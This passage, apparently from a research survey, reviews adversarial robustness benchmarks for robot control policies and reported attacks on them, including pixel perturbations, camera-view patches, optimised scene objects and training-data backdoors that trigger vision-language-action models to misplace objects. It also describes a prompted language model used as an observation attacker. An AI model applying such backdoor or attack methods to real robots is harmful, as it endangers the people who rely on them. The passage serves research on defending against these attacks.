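How far an arm strays under attack may depend on its reach, its weight or the way the policy controls it, but Meta-World can't test this because it has only one arm at one table. The evidence on behaviour-targeted attacks covers only ten of its 50 tasks.

Both benchmarks use rigid objects and simplified contact. Meta-World has doors, drawers and pegs but no cloth, cables or food, and MuJoCo's walking robots move on a flat, uniform floor. MuJoCo can simulate some soft bodies, so their absence comes from the choice of tasks. Simplified contact is a separate problem because, as Tassa and colleagues warned, learning agents find and exploit distortions in a simulator. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning could do the same. SA-RL makes Hopper fall in almost every episode. This might be a real weakness, or it might depend on a detail of simulated contact that a real foot wouldn't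 reproduce. Only a test in a second simulator or on a physical robot could settle this.

Neither suite contains people, and neither charges the policy for dangerous behaviour. An arm that swings through the place where a person would stand loses nothing if it still closes the drawer, and an attacker who minimises the return has no reason to look for such a swing. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, a library of robust training methods, handle safety with a separate cost $c_t$ at each step, which the policy must keep within a budget $d$:

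$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c_t(s_t, a_t)\right] \le d.$$

With such a cost, a test can detect an attack that makes a robot dangerous while its return hardly changes.

Meta-World also gives the policy the exact position and orientation of each object at every step, which no real sensor does. A robot has to estimate them, usually from camera images, and the estimate arrives late and gets worse when the gripper hides the object. Hopper acts every 0.008 seconds, but a camera with 30 frames per second delivers an image every 0.033 seconds, so a Hopper that relied on it would take about four actions per image. Chen and colleagues include delays among their disturbances and present this as an extension of earlier robustness suites. The agents in ARB4WM work from images instead of exact positions, but the simulator draws those images without glare, motion blur or dirt on the lens.

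The usual attack changes single numbers in ways that may match no physical attack. Xu and colleagues found in their 2022 survey that most attacks on observations limit only the size of the change, a rule that came from work on image classifiers. In a robot, the readings depend on each other. The standard budget lets an attacker misreport Hopper's torso angle by at most 0.015 radians in either direction. If the error flips from one extreme to the other between two steps, the torso appears to turn at

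$$\frac{0.03}{0.008} = 3.75 \text{ radians per second},$$

but the attacker can leave the separate reading for turning speed as it was. A fault in a real angle sensor would often disturb both, because many robots compute speed from successive angles. A simple consistency check might therefore expose some of the strongest attacks in the literature.

Both suites use the same physics engine, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent simulators. A fault in the engine also affects every study that uses the faulty release, as happened with the missing contact forces in Ant.

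### Why researchers keep using them

The two suites take much less time to run than tests on a real robot. Andam and colleagues tested 2,328 attackers on each defended policy, with 1,000 episodes per attacker. On a real one-legged robot with eight-second episodes, those tests would take up to 215 days of continuous hopping per policy, not counting the time to train the attackers or pick the robot up. In simulation, attacking one policy took about 1,382 processor hours, which a 64-core machine can finish in less than a day.

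These tasks are also repeatable, because MuJoCo is deterministic, whereas a physical robot's joints warm up and the floor gets scuffed. Because so many people have trained policies on them, readers can tell that a Hopper policy with a clean return of 1,200 was weak even before it was perturbed. A new suite lacks this shared knowledge at first, which may be why designers often start from the old walking robots.

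### Policies that imitate demonstrations

Many newer robot policies don't learn from rewards. In *behaviour cloning*, a network learns to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations. Patil, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *How vulnerable is my policy?*, attacked five policies of this kind:

- Vanilla behaviour cloning computes an action directly from the image.
- LSTM-GMM adds a memory and outputs a mixture of several possible actions.
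- Implicit behaviour cloning gives each candidate action a score, called its energy, and picks the lowest.
- Diffusion Policy starts from a random action and removes the noise step by step.
- VQ-BET picks an action from a learned list and then refines it.

The robot had to lift a small cube (Lift), move a soda can to another bin (Can), fit a square nut over a rod (Square) or push a T-shaped block to a target (Push-T). The attacker knew the policy's parameters and used projected gradient descent to alter each image in 40 small steps, changing each pixel value by up to 16 of 256 brightness levels. The table gives success rates from 50 starting positions for each of three seeds. "Smoothed" means that the policy averaged its actions over 100 noisy copies of each image, a defence known as randomized smoothing.

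| Policy | Lift, no attack | Lift, attacked | Lift, attacked and smoothed | Push-T, no attack | Push-T, attacked | Push-T, attacked and smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 100% | 48% | 52% | 74% | 8% | 8% |
| LSTM-GMM | 100% | 0% | 0% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Implicit | 95% | 21% | 50% | 68% | 38% | 50% |
| Diffusion Policy | 100% | 25% | 98% | 88% | 23% | 24% |
| VQ-BET | 100% | 8% | 66% | 72% | 10% | 10% |

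Smoothing restored Diffusion Policy's performance on Lift but barely helped on Push-T. Patil and colleagues suggest this is because Push-T often has several good moves, such as going round the block to the left or to the right, and the average of two good moves can be a bad one. They don't describe an attack that accounts for the averaging, so the 98% is probably too optimistic.

Patil and colleagues also call Diffusion Policy the most robust of the five, but these numbers don't support that. Under attack, vanilla cloning had a higher success rate than Diffusion Policy on Lift, and so did the implicit policy on Push-T. Diffusion Policy's strength was resisting attacks computed on other policies. To test this, they computed one fixed pattern for each policy, to be added to every image, and tried it on the other policies. The table gives success rates on Square and leaves out the implicit policy,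 which almost never solved that task even without an attack.

| Pattern computed on | Vanilla | LSTM-GMM | Diffusion Policy | VQ-BET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 42% | 36% | 98% | 64% |
| Vanilla | 0% | 8% | 94% | 38% |
| LSTM-GMM | 18% | 0% | 96% | 62% |
| Diffusion Policy | 0% | 0% | 0% | 32% |
| VQ-BET | 26% | 0% | 98% | 0% |

Patterns computed on Diffusion Policy did the most damage to the other policies, but only its own pattern stopped Diffusion Policy on this task. Diffusion Policy was less resistant on Can, where patterns computed on vanilla cloning and VQ-BET each cut its success rate to 42%.

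The fixed pattern took less computation and was sometimes also the stronger attack. On Lift, it reduced vanilla cloning's success rate to 0%, compared with 48% when the perturbation was recomputed for every image. An attacker who recomputes could also have used the fixed pattern, so searching image by image evidently failed to find a better attack. A steady error in one direction probably adds up over an episode, while errors that are as large as possible at each step may partly cancel. CIVA's small set of patterns had a similar advantage over a search through all pixels.

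Diffusion Policy also held up better when it carried out more actions before taking a new image. Patil and colleagues attribute this to the policy receiving fewer false images. The open-loop oscillators of Raffin and colleagues are the extreme case, since they use no feedback. However, a policy that rarely takes new images is slow to correct its own mistakes.

Policies were easier to disrupt on harder tasks. Under random noise, vanilla behavior cloning scored 96% on Lift, 62% on Can and 42% on Square. Some of that drop comes from lower performance without noise, but the pattern suggests that ARB4WM's ten easy Meta-World tasks make its agents look more robust than they would on tasks that need precision.

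### Ordinary changes to the picture

A robot's camera can also mislead it without any attacker, for example when someone knocks the camera sideways or the sun comes out. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) compared changes like these with Carlini and Wagner's optimised attack on policies that play Atari games. The attack searches for the smallest change to the image that alters the policy's action, while the other changes need no access to the policy. The table gives the share of the clean score that each one removed, averaged over ten runs, where 1 is the largest possible loss.

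| Change to the image | Bank Heist | James Bond | River Raid | Time Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised attack | 0.982 | 0.451 | 0.928 | 0.567 |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.966 | 0.913 | 0.951 | 0.663 |
| Rotation by 1.4 to 5 degrees | 0.997 | 0.635 | 0.942 | 0.581 |
| Shift by one or two pixels | 0.985 | 0.865 | 0.935 | 0.623 |
| Change of perspective | 0.998 | 0.865 | 0.968 | 0.624 |

On a fifth game, Pong, every change removed at least 96% of the score. So the ordinary changes lowered scores about as much as the optimised attack did, and often more. Korkmaz also measured visual difference using the internal activity of image-recognition networks, and by that measure many of the ordinary changes were smaller than the attack's.

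The comparison favours the ordinary changes in two ways. The optimised attack works on one image at a time and doesn't plan over the episode, so a learned attacker might have done more damage than any of the ordinary changes. And the strength of each ordinary change differs from game to game, which suggests that Korkmaz looked for settings that hurt performance. Some of these settings alter the image a lot. In River Raid, the brightness change multiplies each pixel value by 2.4 and subtracts 275, which turns everything below about 115 black if the values run from 0 to 255.

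Korkmaz also argues that adversarial training makes policies less robust to ordinary changes than normal training does, but the evidence is mixed. At the strengths of change in the table, both kinds of policy usually collapsed. On Bank Heist, though, the policy trained with SA-Reg's method for games lost only 0.3% of its score to blurring, while the ordinary policy lost 98%. Korkmaz bases the argument on curves that show results as the strength of the change varies. Over a range of small increases in brightness, the adversarially trained policy collapsed and the ordinary one was barely affected. Adversarial training can evidently make a policy less sensitive to tiny pixel changes but more sensitive to a change in the light, although on Bank Heist it made the policy less sensitive to blurring.

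Researchers could run the same test on robots. MuJoCo lets users move the camera and the lights, so a policy that controls the Meta-World arm from images could be tested with a tilted view or in a darker room. The test doesn't apply to policies that receive the standard 39-number observation, which contains no image.

### Attacks on real robot arms

A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the blue cup on the plate", and outputs movements for a robot. These models have become the main target for attacks outside the classic benchmarks, and some of the attacks seem far more feasible for a person to carry out than changing a joint reading.

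Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, design a patch that an attacker could place in the camera's view. The attacker can compute it without knowledge of the model's architecture or the arm. The patch is designed to break the match between the model's internal representations of the image and the instruction, and to push the image representation as far as possible from that of the clean image. They report that the patch substantially raises failure rates on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household tasks, and that their defence recovers much of the loss. LIBERO, like Patil and colleagues' Lift, Can and Square, runs on MuJoCo.

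*Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) replaces the patch with a single specially designed object, which the attacker adds to the scene to make the arm fail to grasp what it should. The object is designed to disrupt three stages of the model's work: planning the path, carrying out the task and controlling individual movements. The researchers tested the attack in simulation and in the real world. It resembles Wang and Liu's rearranged kitchens, except that the object itself is produced by optimisation.

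*AttackVLA* (2025) comes closest to connecting tests in simulation with tests on hardware. It brings together six attacks on the inputs of trained models and three *backdoor* attacks, in which the attacker tampers with the training data so that a trigger later sets off a chosen behaviour. The hardware tests used a Franka Emika arm with seven joints. The normal task was to put the blue cup on the plate, and the backdoors aimed to make the arm put fried chicken on the plate or in the rubbish bin. *AttackVLA* carried over one existing input attack and one existing backdoor to the real arm.

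One input attack is enough to show that such attacks can leave the simulator. It isn't enough to check whether the attack or the policy that ranks highest in simulation also ranks highest on the arm. For that, someone would have to take several policies, including defended ones, and attack all of them in both settings. The agreement between the two rankings could then be expressed as a rank correlation,

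$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{k(k^2-1)},$$

where $k$ is the number of policies and $d_i$ the difference between the two ranks of policy $i$. Suppose that five policies rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in simulation and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on the robot. The correlation is 0.8, which sounds convincing, but a random order would do at least as well in 8 of 120 cases, or about 7% of the time. A useful test would therefore need more than five policies, each with enough trials to rank it reliably. That makes it expensive, though far cheaper than running thousands of learned attackers on hardware.

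### Robust-Gymnasium

Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, set out to cover the whole loop between robot and world in one piece of software, which they presented at the ICLR conference. They add a "disruptor" at each point where something can go wrong:

$$\tilde{s}_t = D_s(s_t), \quad \tilde{r}_t = D_r(r_t), \quad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s}_t), \quad \tilde{a}_t = D_a(a_t), \quad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, \tilde{a}_t).$$

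The disruptor $D_s$ alters the observed state, $D_r$ the observed reward, and $D_a$ the action before it reaches the motors. A fourth disruptor changes the environment's physics $P$ and true reward. Using $D_s$ alone gives the state-adversarial model of Zhang and colleagues, and using $D_a$ alone gives the altered motor commands of Tessler and colleagues. Users can combine disruptors and apply them at every step, at intervals or only after training.

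Unlike the other disruptors, the reward disruptor can harm a policy only while it is still learning, because a trained policy does not use the reward that the disruptor falsifies.

Each disruptor works in one or more of four modes. All disruptors support random disturbance, which adds noise from a normal or uniform distribution. In the adversarial mode, an algorithm of the user's choice picks the disturbance. The other two modes apply to the environment. An internal shift changes the robot, for example by lengthening its torso, and an external disturbance changes its surroundings, for example by adding wind or moving the table.

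The suite has more than 60 tasks in eleven sets. They include the Gymnasium walking tasks, four tasks for a Fetch arm, a kitchen, two families of tasks for a human-like hand, a humanoid with two such hands, twelve tasks for robot arms from the robosuite library, nine control tasks with safety limits, and twelve tasks in which several agents share one body. In one robosuite task, a second arm tries to stop the first from opening a door. The suite has many more bodies than Meta-World, which uses only a Sawyer arm. Its limits on speed and falls add a form of safety constraint, but none of the tasks include people.

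The other gaps remain largely open. Ten of the eleven sets run on MuJoCo, and the other runs on Box2D, a two-dimensional engine for games. Meta-World isn't among the sets, and Gu and colleagues mention it only as a related benchmark. Their task lists include changes to the robot's physics for the Gymnasium walking tasks, but for most of the other sets they cover only changes to the state, the action and the reward.

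The suite was used to test ten existing training methods. The results are mostly curves of return during training, so the table describes them in words.

| Task | Disturbance | Methods | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | normal noise on states or actions, standard deviation 0.1 or 0.15 | PPO, SAC | return falls as noise grows, most when noise starts only after training |
| Ant | gravity between normal and about double, varying wind | OMPO | clear loss |
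| Hopper | varying torso and foot length | OMPO | clear loss |
| Opening a door, lifting a block | linked changes, such as the block's position and colour | RSC, ATLA, DBC | RSC holds up best |
| Walker2d with safety costs | noise on actions or on the observed cost | PCRPO, CRPO | PCRPO holds up best |
| HalfCheetah controlled by two agents | noise on states, actions or rewards | MAPPO, IPPO | both lose return, less if only some agents are affected |
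| Ant | a language model rewrites the observation | PPO | larger loss than under uniform noise |

The two comparisons with a clear winner need some caution. Some of the people who built the suite had developed both winning methods, RSC and PCRPO. RSC was also designed for linked changes like those in the door and lifting tasks, whereas ATLA was designed to resist small false readings. PCRPO did better with the disturbance than without it. Gu and colleagues suggest that some disturbance during training can help, but each single-agent experiment used three random seeds, so the gain could also be chance.

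The suite's most unusual adversary is the language model. At set intervals, a program sends it the current observation, the current and previous rewards, and a permitted range for the noise. The prompt tells it to act as an adversary and, if the reward has risen, to "slightly revise" the observation. The robot receives the model's answer as its observation. In the test on Ant, the range was 0.2 to 0.8, and attacks every 100 steps harmed performance more than attacks every 500 steps.

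The language model did more damage than uniform noise, but that is weak evidence of a strong attack. Gu and colleagues' sample code states the allowed range only in the prompt and doesn't check that the model's answer stays within it, so the model may sometimes have made larger changes than the noise did. The model also doesn't plan, has no access to the policy and learns nothing from one episode to the next. Gu and colleagues didn't compare it with SA-RL or PA-AD, which both pushed Ant's return below zero.

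The visible damage from one false observation in 100 steps is also surprising, since a false image at every sixth step had little effect on the agents in ARB4WM. If the disturbance was active during training, as in most of the suite's experiments, it may have harmed PPO's learning more than its control of the robot. The task also varied between experiments. The language-model test used version 4 of Ant and the gravity test used version 5, and the two versions have observations of different lengths by default.

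### The Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite

The main older suite for robust training is much smaller. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *RRLS*, the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite, adapted six MuJoCo tasks: Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker, balancing a pole on a cart, and getting a humanoid to stand up. The suite doesn't falsify observations. It varies the physics, and the aim is the best worst case:

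$$\max_\pi \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} J(\pi, p),$$

where $J(\pi, p)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ under physics $p$, and $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of permitted physics. For each task, the suite defines three such sets, which vary one, two or three physical parameters. It also includes the force attackers from Pinto and colleagues' RARL.

Xu and colleagues explain that finding the policy with the best worst-case performance over an arbitrary set is computationally intractable (NP-hard), so theorists often assume that the worst physics can differ independently for every state and action. Under that assumption, Hopper's torso could be heavy in mid-air and light on landing. The sets in RRLS avoid this simplification because their parameters are ordinary physical quantities, such as a mass. Zouitine and colleagues also test their four baseline methods in static environments, where the physics stays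 the same throughout.

The result depends largely on how wide the set of parameter values is. In the humanoid stand-up task, the torso mass ranges from 0.1 to 16, a factor of 160. The worst case over such a range may come from an extreme value that no real robot would have. With a published set, everyone at least uses the same extreme.

The table compares the suites with Chen and colleagues' library, which two of Robust-Gymnasium's authors helped to build.

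| | RRLS | Robust-Gymnasium | RobustRLlib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | worst case over a set of physics | many disturbances on many tasks | reusable training methods and a common test |
| Tasks | 6 | over 60 | control tasks, humanoids, vision-language-action tasks |
| False observations | no | yes | yes |
| Altered actions | yes | yes | yes |
| Changed physics | yes | yes | yes |
| Delays | no | no | yes |
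| Safety costs | no | nine tasks | yes |

RobustRLlib also connects to Isaac Lab, Nvidia's framework for training many simulated robots in parallel. Isaac Lab has traditionally run on Nvidia's own PhysX, so the connection gives researchers a partial way to avoid relying on one physics engine.

The library contains 17 robust training methods, which Chen and colleagues tested under 273 settings of the disturbances. The robust methods beat the standard ones on average, but both groups got much worse as the disturbances grew. The kind of disturbance a method was designed for didn't reliably predict where it did well. If that holds up, a defence against false observations needs tests against pushes and weight changes too. Like the average over a grid of masses and frictions, the average over 273 settings depends on which settings the researchers included. The library's online methods leave out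 RADIAL, WocaR-RL and PA-ATLA, three of the main defences against false observations on the walking tasks.

Neither RRLS nor Robust-Gymnasium has become a standard so far. The later edition of the 2024 survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* calls both promising but still young, with limited adoption compared with general robustness software. In their 2026 attack studies, Andam and colleagues, Yamabe and colleagues and the team behind ARB4WM each assembled their own attacks and budgets. They would have gained little by switching to either suite, because RRLS has no false observations and Robust-Gymnasium has no Meta-World tasks. Robust-Gymnasium's featured adversary also has not been compared with the learned attackers that these studies rely on. Chen and colleagues describe the two suites as the most closely related work to their own, but built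 a third test platform.
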